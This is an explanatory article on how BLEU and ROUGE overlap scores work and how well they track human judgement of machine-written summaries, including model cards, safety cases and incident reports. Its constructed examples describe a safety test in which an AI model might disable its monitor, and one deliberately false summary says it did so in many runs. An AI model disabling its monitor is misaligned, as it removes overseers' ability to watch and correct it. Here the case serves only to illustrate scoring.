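# ROUGE, BLEU and human judgement: what text-overlap scores show about AI-written summaries and safety documents

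## What overlap scores are and what they are used to judge

BLEU and ROUGE are formulas for scoring computer-written text. Each counts the words and word sequences that the text shares with another text, usually one that a person wrote for the same purpose. BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation, while ROUGE dates from 2004 and comes from automatic summarisation. Researchers call such formulas n-gram overlap metrics, or overlap scores for short, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. An ordinary computer can score thousands of texts in minutes without anyone reading them. Researchers now report overlap scores for many kinds of text besides translations and news summaries, including documents that help people decide whether a system is safe.

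Suppose an engineer has a language model summarize the log of an industrial accident in one page, and a program compares that page with one a colleague has already written about the same accident. A high ROUGE-L score means that the two pages share many words in the same order. The score does not measure whether the model's page names the right valve or puts the alarm before the shutdown, because the program did not compare the page with the log. How far a high score is evidence of accuracy is an empirical question that researchers have studied for more than twenty years.

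The source is the document, code or record that someone wants summarised, which in the example is the log. The reference is the model answer, here the colleague's page. A summary is faithful if it states only what the source supports. It is complete if it contains what the reader needs from the source, and relevant if it keeps to that. A summary can easily have one of these properties without the others. A single correct sentence about the accident would be faithful but incomplete, while a page that covered every event could still describe one of them incorrectly.

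*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, adopts an existing distinction between two kinds of unfaithful statements, or hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source, as when a former candidate for mayor of London becomes a former mayor of London. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source does not contain, so it may be true even though it is unfaithful. A news reader might welcome a correct extra fact, but someone using a summary in place of an accident log probably would not, since they could not check the fact against the log.

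Four kinds of technical document recur in the research on overlap scores and safety. A code summary briefly describes in ordinary language what a piece of code does, and the usual reference is the comment a programmer left beside the code. A model card is a structured document that states what an AI model is, how its developers tested it, and what its uses and limits are. A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An incident report describes an event in which a system failed or caused harm, including the sequence of events, the cause, and how people responded.

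### BLEU

A group at IBM led by Kishore Papineni published BLEU in 2002. Developers of translation systems wanted to know each day whether their latest changes had helped, but a round of human evaluation could take months. BLEU is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy" because the score was meant to stand in for human judges when developers could not get them.

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. For a given n,

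$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(C(g),\, R(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} C(g)}$$

Here g runs over the distinct n-grams of the generated text, C(g) is the number of times g occurs in that text, and R(g) is the number of times it occurs in the reference. If there are several references, R(g) is the highest count in any one of them. Papineni and colleagues called taking the smaller count "clipping". Without it, a text containing only the word "the" would have perfect single-word precision against almost any English reference. For a test set of many sentences, the program adds up the numerators and denominators separately over all sentences, then divides.

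The full score combines the precisions for n = 1 up to n = N in a geometric mean and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \ln p_n\right)$$

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The weights w<sub>n</sub> add up to 1. In the standard version, which many papers call BLEU-4, N is 4 and each weight is 1/4, so the exponential term is the fourth root of the product of the four precisions. The letter c is the length of the generated text in words, and r is the length of the reference, or of the reference closest in length if there are several. Without the penalty, a system could score well by printing only the few words most likely to be right, because precision alone favours short texts. Papineni and colleagues preferred a length penalty to recall because their tests used several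 references with different wordings, and a good translation needs only one of the wordings. The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

### ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L

Summaries raise a different worry. A summariser must pick out the content that matters, and a summary made of accurate but minor details has failed. Chin-Yew Lin, at the University of Southern California, therefore built the original ROUGE measures around recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the generated summary contains. The name stands for "recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation". The basic measure is

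$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\sum_{S \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{g \in S} M(g)}{\sum_{S \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{g \in S} K(g)}$$

The script R is the set of references, and S is one reference in it. K(g) is the number of times the n-gram g occurs in S. M(g), the number of matches, is the smaller of K(g) and the number of times g occurs in the generated summary. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of adjacent words. The numerator is close to BLEU's, but the denominator counts the n-grams in the references, while BLEU's counts those in the generated text.

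ROUGE-L does without a fixed n. It rests on the longest common subsequence of two texts, the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Let X be a reference of m words, Y a generated text of n words, and LCS(X, Y) the length of their longest common subsequence. Then recall, precision and their combination F are

$$R = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

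The number β sets the weight of recall relative to precision. With β = 1, the formula becomes F1 = 2PR / (P + R), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. The ROUGE-L score in current papers is usually this F1. In his evaluations of summaries, Lin set β so high that only recall counted.

That is one of several settings that can change the score for the same texts. Some programs treat a summary as one string of words, while others look for common subsequences sentence by sentence and pool them. Programs also differ in how they split text into words and whether they reduce words to their stems. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, examined 110 conference papers from 2023 and found no implementation details in 63.6% of those that used BLEU and 62.6% of those that used ROUGE. Two papers that report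 the same ROUGE-L score may therefore have measured different things.

### How researchers compare a score with human judgement

An overlap score can substitute for human judgement if it rises and falls with the judgements of people who read the same texts. Researchers usually express this relationship as a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Three such coefficients are in common use.

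Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when each text or system is plotted by its metric score and its human rating. A value of 1 means they lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. A single extreme point can change it a lot. Spearman's coefficient is the same calculation on ranks instead of raw values, so it measures only how similarly the metric and the people rank the texts or systems. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs that the metric and the people order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a Kendall value of 0.5 means they order three out of four pairs the same way.

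No correlation coefficient marks the point at which a metric becomes good enough, but Ehud Reiter of the University of Aberdeen, a longtime critic of both scores, suggests a threshold borrowed from other sciences. He writes in *Why is ROUGE so popular?* (2022) that a useful metric should correlate with high-quality human evaluation at 0.7 or more, and ideally at 0.85. This rule of thumb is helpful for reading the many coefficients in this literature.

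Any such coefficient also depends on what each data point represents. For a system-level correlation, researchers average the metric scores of all the texts each system produced, do the same with the human ratings, and correlate the averages. Ten systems therefore give ten points, however many summaries each one wrote. For a summary-level correlation, called segment-level in translation research, they compare metric scores with human ratings on individual texts, for instance by correlating the scores of different summaries of the same article and then averaging over articles. The system-level figure is often much higher, because errors on single texts partly cancel out in an average. A metric can therefore correctly identify the better of two systems overall even if it is close to useless for judging a single text.

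Someone choosing between two summarisation systems needs agreement at the system level, while the engineer with one page about one accident needs agreement at the level of the single summary. Gehrmann and colleagues draw a similar line between selecting the best model and characterising how good it is, and they argue that current practice serves model selection. They also cite a 2018 review by Reiter, which concluded that BLEU is useful for diagnosing translation systems during development but should not be used on single segments.

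Both scores were first supported by evidence at the system level only. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) describes the task, data and statistics used to first validate each major metric. For BLEU, these were Chinese-to-English translations and Pearson correlations across systems. In the original BLEU experiment, Papineni and colleagues asked a group of English speakers and a group of bilingual speakers to rate translations from five "systems", two of which were human translators, on a five-point scale. BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the first group's ratings and 0.96 with the second's. These correlations are high, but each is based on only five data points, and the gap in quality between machine and human translation in 2002 was wide enough for a fairly crude measure to detect.

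Lin tested ROUGE on summaries of news articles from the Document Understanding Conferences of 2001 to 2003, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and reported all three coefficients. The human judges rated coverage, which is how much of the content of a person's model summary the system's summary also expressed. The first evidence for ROUGE therefore concerned something close to completeness, measured against a reference, and not faithfulness to the source. Not testing faithfulness mattered less at the time because most summarisation systems copied whole sentences from the articles, and a copied sentence seldom contradicts its source. Language models compose new sentences, so the old evidence does not automatically apply to them.

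Oliva and colleagues point out that nearly every metric correlated well with human judgement when it was introduced, but each was tested on its own task and data with its own statistic, so the correlations cannot be compared. A correlation measured on Chinese news translation is little evidence of how well a metric works on model cards.

### How common the scores are, and what people take them to show

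BLEU and ROUGE became standard within a few years. In *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of evaluation in natural language generation, Reiter (2026) recalls that none of the 25 papers at the field's main specialist conference in 1990 contained a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. By 2000 researchers were trying many methods and had settled on none. By 2010 researchers in the wider field of language processing expected a translation paper to report BLEU and a summarisation paper to report ROUGE. Specialists in language generation still insisted on human evaluation, partly because studies suggested that the metrics were unreliable for their tasks.

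Summarisation came to depend on its overlap score, ROUGE, more heavily than any other task depended on its own. Reiter quotes a survey by Gehrmann and colleagues, which found that every paper introducing a new summarisation model at the 2021 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics used ROUGE, and 69% used only ROUGE. Summarisation researchers told Reiter that a new model with poor ROUGE scores was almost impossible to publish, whatever other evidence supported it. Reiter also describes a master's student who presented ROUGE scores and sample summaries from several popular models. All the summaries shown were deeply flawed, and many contained invented content that ruled them out for the intended use. The student found this hard to accept because the scores were good and every paper on the subject relied on them.

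Reiter contrasts this with machine translation, where researchers had by then examined BLEU closely, proposed better alternatives and worked seriously on human evaluation. Relying on BLEU alone had also been a strong habit. In a collection of language-processing benchmarks, *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance* (2022) found BLEU used without another metric in 80.2% of cases, and ROUGE used alone in nine of 24.

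Recent counts show that translation research is moving away from BLEU faster than summarisation research is moving away from ROUGE. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 that dealt with the most common text-generation tasks. The share of translation papers that reported BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, while COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, reached 39%. In summarisation, ROUGE still dominates, now together with BERTScore, which compares texts as numerical vectors. Across all tasks, about 95% of papers used some automatic metric. In 2025, 46% used a large language model to judge the outputs, and 43% used human judges. The extraction made some errors, but a check by human annotators suggests that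 it is accurate enough to show trends of this size.

Researchers have mostly used the newer methods alongside overlap scores instead of replacing them. Yang and colleagues call this metric inertia and trace part of it to the datasets, which typically include one reference per item and so make it natural to compare output with that reference. Reiter sees a deeper problem arising from the quality of current output. If a model can write a better text than the person who wrote the reference, it is strange to judge the model's text by how closely it matches the reference.

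The scores are also used well beyond their original tasks. Of 113 studies in *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025), a review of text generation in medicine, 74 used ROUGE and 60 used BLEU, and some used one of these and nothing else. Only 36 used a rating scale, the most common form of human evaluation. For code summaries, *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) lists ten new papers from 2024. Six relied on n-gram metrics alone, three combined them with vector-based metrics, and one used only human evaluation. This is a small sample, but the pattern matches the larger counts.

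Few authors say what they believe they are measuring. Schmidtová and colleagues recorded 634 uses of automatic metrics in the papers they surveyed, including 95 of BLEU and 92 of ROUGE. In 76.9% of all uses, authors gave no reason for choosing the metric. In another 10.3%, the reason was that earlier work had used it. Authors cited a correlation with human judgement for only five metrics. Yang and colleagues examined 50 papers in more detail to see whether they named the quality each metric was supposed to measure. The papers did so for 12% of the mentions of BLEU and 11% of those of ROUGE, and the qualities they named varied. One paper used ROUGE to measure relevance, while others used it to measure the reuse of text, or grammar and redundancy.

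Authors who explain why they report an overlap score sometimes claim a lot for it. *Enhancing Neural Code Representation with Additional Context* (2025), a paper on code summaries, justifies its use of ROUGE-L by saying that structural similarity between texts is "essential for capturing the order and meaning of code's logic and intention". But ROUGE-L compares the order of words in two English descriptions and does not take the code as input. The score can therefore reflect the code's logic only to the extent that the reference description does and the words shared by the two descriptions convey it.

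## What follows from the formulas themselves

Some of the disagreement between overlap scores and human readers follows from arithmetic alone. Here is a constructed example. The reference comes from a report on a safety test, in which a separate program, the monitor, watched an AI model at work:

> The model did not disable its monitor in any of the 40 test runs.

One summariser produces a near-copy that is false:

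> The model did disable its monitor in many of the 40 test runs.

Another produces a true paraphrase:

> Across 40 trials, monitoring was never switched off by the system.

### Scoring the two sentences

If the program ignores capitals and punctuation, the reference has 14 words, the false sentence 13 and the paraphrase 11. ROUGE-L F1 equals twice the length of the longest common subsequence, divided by the total length of the two texts. The false sentence shares 12 words with the reference in the same order, all of its words except "many". The paraphrase shares only "the" and "40", which appear in the opposite order in the reference, so its longest common subsequence is one word.

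$$F1_{\text{false}} = \frac{2 \times 12}{14 + 13} = \frac{24}{27} \approx 0.89 \qquad F1_{\text{true}} = \frac{2 \times 1}{14 + 11} = \frac{2}{25} = 0.08$$

BLEU-4 needs the counts for runs of one to four words:

| n | False sentence: matches / n-grams | Precision | True paraphrase: matches / n-grams | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 / 13 | 0.92 | 2 / 11 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 9 / 12 | 0.75 | 0 / 10 | 0 |
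| 3 | 6 / 11 | 0.55 | 0 / 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 / 10 | 0.30 | 0 / 8 | 0 |

The fourth root of the product of the false sentence's precisions is 0.58. The sentence is one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 14/13), or 0.93, and the score is about 0.54. The paraphrase scores 0, because a single zero precision makes the whole product zero. This is partly a result of scoring only one sentence. BLEU was designed to pool counts over a whole test set, where other sentences would supply some matches. Many programs also "smooth" the formula by adding a small amount to zero counts. Smoothing would raise the paraphrase's score slightly above zero, but it would still be far below the false sentence's score.

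The scores also depend on how the program splits text. If it treats the final full stop as a word, as many BLEU programs do, the false sentence's score rises from 0.54 to 0.58. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found that scores on real translation data differed by up to 1.8 points on the 100-point scale between common configurations, mostly because researchers had split and normalised the reference differently.

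A paraphrase with almost no words in common is an extreme case, so it is worth trying true sentences that stay closer to the reference:

| Sentence | True? | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model did disable its monitor in many of the 40 test runs. | No | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| The model did disable its monitor in none of the 40 test runs. | Yes | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| The model never disabled its monitor in any of the 40 test runs. | Yes | 0.81 | 0.65 |
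| Across 40 trials, monitoring was never switched off by the system. | Yes | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two sentences contradict each other but have identical scores. Neither "many" nor "none" occurs in the reference, and replacing one unmatched word with another doesn't change the score. BLEU ranks the third sentence above the false one, but for a reason unrelated to truth. The third sentence's two unmatched words are adjacent, so they break fewer n-grams than the false sentence's two separate changes. ROUGE-L ranks the third sentence below the false one unless the program reduces words to their stems, in which case "disabled" matches "disable" and the two sentences tie at 0.89.

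Something similar happens with real output. *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) compares two translations of a sentence about Iran's decision to boycott a conference. One came from a fully automatic system. For the other, English speakers chose among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The automatic translation matched 27 single words and 10 four-word runs in the references, and the edited one matched 24 and 12, so BLEU barely distinguishes them. The automatic translation never conveyed that there was a boycott, and two judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it expressed. The edited one had "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott". BLEU gave no credit for that wording, but the judges gave the translation 5 and 4.

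### The price of one wrong word

Take a text of n words that is identical to its reference and replace one word with a different one. The longest common subsequence is now n − 1 words and both texts still have n words, so precision, recall and F1 all equal

$$\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Replacing one word in a 50-word summary that otherwise matches its reference gives an F1 of 0.98. For a 200-word summary, F1 is 0.995. The formula doesn't take into account which word is replaced, so changing "the" to "a" lowers the score exactly as much as changing "not" to "indeed", or 40 runs to 4. Inserting a word lowers the score even less. If someone adds "not" to a 50-word summary, all 50 words of the reference still match and F1 is 100/101, or 0.99.

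A substitution lowers BLEU more, because each word belongs to several n-grams, but the size of the drop depends on the word's position. In the middle of a 50-word text, replacing one word normally breaks the match for one word, two pairs, three triples and four four-word sequences, and BLEU falls to about 0.95. Replacing the last word breaks only one n-gram of each length, and BLEU is 0.98. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that BLEU weighs all words equally, so leaving out a content word lowers the score no more than leaving out a function word.

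Overlap scores are worst at reflecting factual errors in long documents with few critical facts. The longer the text, the less a single error can lower the score, though the error may matter just as much to the reader. Researchers have tested this prediction by inserting errors into real summaries. Even without such tests, the formulas imply that differences in style, which may affect a third of the words in a good summary, will usually lower the score more than a reversed finding that affects one word.

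### Word order and perfect scores

BLEU registers word order only within runs of up to four words. Callison-Burch and colleagues worked out how much freedom this leaves. Mark a break in the generated sentence wherever two neighbouring words do not form a pair found in a reference. Every longer matching run lies wholly between two breaks, since each pair inside it must match as well. The pieces between the breaks can therefore go in any order without losing a match. A sentence of k words with b matching pairs has k − b pieces, so there are

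$$(k-b)!$$

orderings that score at least as well. Their example was a sentence of 18 words and punctuation marks with 10 matching pairs, which gives 8!, or 40,320 orderings. For some sentences from a 2005 translation evaluation the number exceeded 10<sup>73</sup>. The number shrinks as the output gets closer to a reference, so this weakness matters less for good translations than for poor ones.

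The false sentence about the monitor has 13 words and nine matching pairs of adjacent words. These pairs join the words into four pieces, which can be arranged in 24 orders. One of these is "of the 40 test runs many disable its monitor in the model did", which still has a BLEU score of 0.54. But its ROUGE-L score falls from 0.89 to 0.44, because ROUGE-L requires the shared words to be in the same order across the whole text.

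A perfect BLEU score does not rule out an error either. Callison-Burch and colleagues note that BLEU is 1 for an exact copy of a reference, but also for any text that is long enough and whose n-grams, up to four words, all match. Repetitive text makes the second case possible even with a single reference. Here is another constructed pair, with the reference first:

> The monitor was on during the test of model A and the monitor was off during the test of model B.

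> The monitor was off during the test of model A and the monitor was on during the test of model B.

Both statements in the second sentence are wrong. Yet the same three words precede both "on" and "off", and the same three words follow both, so the two sentences contain exactly the same runs of one, two, three and four words. BLEU-4, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are therefore all exactly 1, and ROUGE-L is 19/21, or 0.90.

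If a generated text has a ROUGE-L F1 of exactly 1, it has the same words as the reference in the same order, apart from differences the program ignores, such as capitals or word endings. This is because the score requires the longest common subsequence to be as long as both texts. The generated text is then as faithful to the source as the reference is, so if the reference's writer got the name of a valve wrong, the generated text contains the same error.

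For two texts of 100 words each, a score of 0.9 means that 90 words match in order and ten do not. Those ten could be harmless synonyms or wrong figures, and the score would be the same.

### Length and shared template text

Precision and recall can differ widely when a text is much shorter or longer than its reference. If the 14-word reference sentence is shortened to "The model did not disable its monitor", its ROUGE-L precision is 1, because all seven words match, but its recall is only 0.5. Removing "not" makes the text contradict the reference, but its precision is still 1, because ROUGE-L allows gaps and the remaining six words are in the right order. A 140-word text that contains the whole reference sentence has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, regardless of the content of the other 126 words.

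F1 was meant to balance precision and recall, and it allows systems with different output lengths to appear in one ranking, but length still affects the score. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, had the same systems produce summaries of different lengths and found that ROUGE F1 changed with length in a clear but non-linear way. A baseline that writes headlines by copying the first few words of the input does not get better at choosing content when it copies more of them, yet *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) reports that copying about 18 words instead of the customary eight raises its ROUGE-1 F1 by 4.2 points on the 100-point scale.

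Systems with similar scores can also write summaries of different lengths. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) compares two summarisation systems with very similar ROUGE-1 F1 scores, although one writes summaries around 40% longer. It recommends treating length as a separate aspect of quality. Sun and colleagues instead divide a system's score by that of a random system with the same average output length. In their small human evaluation, people preferred short summaries when asked about wordiness but rated longer ones higher overall, so a preference for longer summaries is not always a mistake.

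Dividing by a chance score would help with another problem, shared template text. Suppose two documents of equal length fill in the same form, and a share τ of each consists of the form's own headings and stock phrases. If a share q of the remaining words also matches in order, section by section, then

$$F1 \ge \tau + (1-\tau)\,q$$

If a shared template makes up 60% of each of two documents, they score 0.6 even with no other words in common. The template also shrinks the differences between scores. A document whose own content matches the reference at 0.2 gets 0.68, and one that matches at 0.6 gets 0.84, so a gap of 0.4 in content becomes a gap of 0.16 in the score. This can affect documents written to a fixed structure, such as safety cases and model cards. A researcher can measure the baseline by scoring two unrelated documents that follow the same template. If they get 0.65, a score of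 0.7 is little evidence that two documents have similar content.

Code has the same problem, because unrelated programs share many n-grams through syntax and coding conventions. CrystalBLEU, a variant of BLEU, therefore leaves out the most frequent n-grams. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a study of language models that write scripts for driving simulations, uses it and removes the 500 most frequent. The study reports that CrystalBLEU's developers found it better than BLEU at distinguishing equivalent from non-equivalent code. This keeps stock phrases out of the count, but a wrong value in the remaining text still lowers the score no more than any other unmatched word.

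### Overlap with the source

The calculations so far compare a text with a reference. The same formulas can compare it with its source instead, which removes the need for a reference and seems closer to measuring faithfulness. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this change narrows the gap between similarity scores and methods built to check facts.

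But a score based on overlap with the source rewards copying. The highest possible score goes to a text that repeats the source in full, which is perfectly faithful and useless as a summary. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) proposes a source-overlap metric that multiplies the score by a length penalty,

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(20\,\frac{|s|}{|d|} - 10\right)}$$

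where |s| is the length of the summary and |d| that of the source document. The penalty is negligible for a summary one-tenth as long as the source, halves the score at half the length, and reduces it almost to zero for a full copy. The metric also gives more weight to words that are frequent in this document and rare in others. That raises the price of getting a name wrong, but it probably lowers the price of a missing "not", since "not" is common in most documents.

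Even with these repairs, the metric measures copying, and copying indicates faithfulness only under certain conditions. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) examined two simple measures of copying. Coverage is the percentage of the summary's words that also occur in the source, and density is the average length of the passages that the summary copies. They tested how often each measure identified the more faithful of two systems, using 16 news summarisation systems whose summaries people had already rated for faithfulness. Coverage was right for 57% of pairs and density for 81%, which is about as often as the better of two models trained to detect unfaithful summaries.

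Then they repeated the comparison using only the systems that people had rated as highly faithful and that copied relatively little. Density was right for only 40% of these pairs, which is worse than chance, and the two trained models did no better. Density had worked on the full set because the systems differed widely in how much they copied, and those that copied more made fewer errors. Systems that all paraphrase mostly lack this variation in copying. Current language models write summaries in their own words, so they resemble this second group more than the full set.

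*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) finds much the same for individual summaries. A small classifier was trained to predict human verdicts from surface features such as word overlap, and the summaries were sorted by how well it did. Every specialised factuality metric tested did best on the summaries where surface features were already enough to predict the verdict. Overlap with the source is therefore informative for many summaries, but it fails on those that readers most need help judging.

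In the monitor example, if the source contains the reference sentence, "The model did disable its monitor" has 100% coverage, because deleting a word from a sentence introduces no new ones. The true paraphrase, which uses "trials", "switched off" and "system", has low coverage unless those words appear elsewhere in the source.

### What verbatim copying guarantees

Copying whole sentences is safer than copying individual words. A sentence copied exactly from the source cannot have lost its "not" or gained a wrong number. A program can check for exact copying by searching the source for the complete sentence, which gives a yes or no instead of a degree of overlap.

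The same applies to fixed fields, such as a date, a serial number or the number of test runs. If the summary must state the software version in a set format, an exact match with the same field in the source shows that the version is right. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002), BLEU's developers Papineni, Roukos and colleagues tested BLEU alongside a second metric that looked for the reference's names and numbers in the translation and accepted only exact matches, after minor normalisation. Even professional translators gave names in exactly the same form only about 80% of the time for French and Spanish, and around 60% for Arabic and Chinese. Exact matching therefore works well for fixed formats but produces false alarms when the format varies. The check must also compare the same field in both texts, because a program that searches the whole text for "40" will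 accept a summary that reports 40 failures instead of 40 runs.

The meaning of a whole sentence, unlike that of a field, can depend on the sentences around it. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) studied 1,600 summaries made entirely of sentences or parts of sentences from news articles, with 16 systems each summarising the same 100 articles. Four annotators trained in language processing or computer science spent about three months checking the summaries for five kinds of problem, and found at least one in 484 of them (30.3%). Every word in all the summaries came from the source, so coverage could not have distinguished these 484 from the rest.

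| Problem | Share of summaries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A word such as "that" or "they" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% | "That's why" an army team will collect rubbish on Everest now follows a sentence about climbers failing to reach the top |
| Such a word has no clear referent | 15.4% | "Its website" could belong to an energy company or to the regulator that fined it |
| Two passages connect falsely | 1.1% | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs straight into "to clean up the trash" |
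| A passage lacks the context it needs | 10.7% | The summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% | A report on a steak-eating contest mentions the football players and wrestlers but not the woman who beat them |

Only the summaries with wrong references or false connections, at most about 5% of all summaries, state something that the source does not support. The rest of the headline 30% are ambiguous or give a wrong impression, and a careful reader might notice that something is missing. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same news collection in which about 30% and 42% of summaries written in new words were unfaithful, so copying did reduce errors compared with the systems of that time.

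Two of the 16 systems in their study were "oracles", which had access to the reference and chose the passages that maximised ROUGE. The oracle that could select parts of sentences had by far the highest ROUGE-2 score, 33.4, and also the most problems, an average of 1.04 per summary. A system that took the first three sentences of each article had a ROUGE-2 score of 13.0 and only 0.05 problems per summary, because the opening of a news article usually makes sense by itself. No one could deploy an oracle, but it shows the effect of choosing passages for their overlap alone. Across all 1,600 summaries, the correlation between ROUGE-2 and the number of problems was close to zero.

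Omission is even harder to detect from overlap with the source. Suppose a test log reads: "The monitor stayed on in runs 1 to 39. In run 40 the model disabled it." A summary that copies only the first sentence is grammatical and true, and its precision against the log is 1. Its recall would be lower because of the missing sentence, but recall against a source falls with everything a summary leaves out, and a summary has to leave out most of its source. Comparing the summary with a reference that mentions run 40 would work better, since the summary would lose credit for those words, but it would lose the same credit for leaving out seven unimportant words.

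## Human ratings as the standard: what measurement theory requires

An overlap score can miss a serious error, but the formulas do not show how often this happens with real summaries. To find out, researchers compare the scores with people's judgements of the same texts, which they treat as the standard. But human ratings are measurements too and contain errors, so when a metric and a group of raters disagree, either may be wrong. Educational testers have long faced a similar problem, because they have to infer a pupil's ability from marks. Their theory requires any measurement to be reliable and valid.

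### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and there are several ways to repeat one. A researcher who asks a language model to rate the same summary twice may get a 3 and then a 4. Two engineers who read the same accident summary may give it a 2 and a 5. An overlap score stays the same whenever the same program compares the same two texts, but it can change with the reference or the software. A summary may have a ROUGE-L score of 0.45 against one colleague's page and 0.25 against another's, though both pages are good, and two programs for computing ROUGE-L may return different numbers for the same pair of texts.

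A measurement is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. People can count the commas in a summary with perfect reliability, but the count doesn't show whether the summary is accurate. Testers look for several kinds of evidence of validity. A measure has content validity if it covers every part of the quality in question. A faithfulness checklist for accident summaries that covers names and times but not causes lacks content validity, however carefully people fill it in. A measure has criterion validity if it predicts an outcome that matters in itself, or agrees with a measure that people already trust. If ROUGE had criterion validity for medical summaries, doctors would correct less in summaries with high scores. Reiter wrote in 2022 that he knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts usefulness in practice, and that the few earlier studies he knew of had not found good correlations.

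Convergent validity means that different measures of the same quality agree, as when two groups of raters with different instructions rank the same summaries identically for faithfulness. Discriminant validity, also called divergent validity, means that measures of different qualities can give different results. If a rater's marks for fluency and faithfulness always rise and fall together, even for well-written summaries that contain false statements, at least one set of marks does not measure the quality it is supposed to measure.

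### From exam marks to text metrics

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, carried these tools over from educational testing to metrics for generated text. In their analogy, the summarisation systems are the examinees, the articles in the test set are the exam questions, and the metric is the marking scheme. A system's observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an independent random error E that averages out to zero over many repetitions. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between systems:

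$$X = T + E, \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

Nobody can observe T or E, so the framework estimates reliability in two ways and then examines validity in two more:

1. **Stability.** The researcher runs the metric twice on the same summaries and correlates the two sets of system scores.
2. **Consistency across articles.** The researcher tests whether different articles lead to similar scores for the systems, using Cronbach's coefficient α.
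3. **Concurrent validity.** This is a form of criterion validity. The researcher correlates the metric with an accepted measure, usually expert ratings.
4. **Construct validity.** The researcher tabulates the correlations between every combination of rater and quality, which shows convergent and divergent validity together. A factor analysis then tests how many underlying qualities would explain the pattern.

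If J is the number of articles, Y<sub>j</sub> a system's score on article j, and X now the sum of its scores over all articles, Cronbach's coefficient is

$$\alpha = \frac{J}{J-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{j} \mathrm{Var}(Y_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}\right)$$

α is close to 1 when the same systems do well on every article, because the variance of the sum is then much larger than the sum of the variances. It is close to 0 when different systems do well on different articles.

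Xiao and colleagues tried the framework on 1,700 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 17 systems. The summaries came from SummEval, a public collection in which three experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency (faithfulness to the source), fluency and relevance. The 16 metrics ranged from ROUGE and BLEU to G-Eval, which prompts a large language model to rate each summary.

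ROUGE is a fixed formula, so it gave the same scores on every run. G-Eval's scores varied between runs, more with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, and some of the metrics built on language models fell below the conventional reliability threshold of 0.9. But ROUGE became less consistent across articles as its n-grams got longer. Four-word matches are rare, so a system's ROUGE-4 score probably depends on a few articles, and Xiao and colleagues advise using a larger test set for it.

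The reliability estimate also shows how large a difference between two systems must be to be meaningful. For METEOR, an overlap score that also accepts synonyms, the standard deviation across systems was 0.38 on a normalised scale and the consistency estimate was 0.966. The standard error is therefore 0.38 × √(1 − 0.966), or 0.07, and Xiao and colleagues suggest paying little attention to smaller differences. This threshold is lenient because both systems' scores contain error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 0.10.

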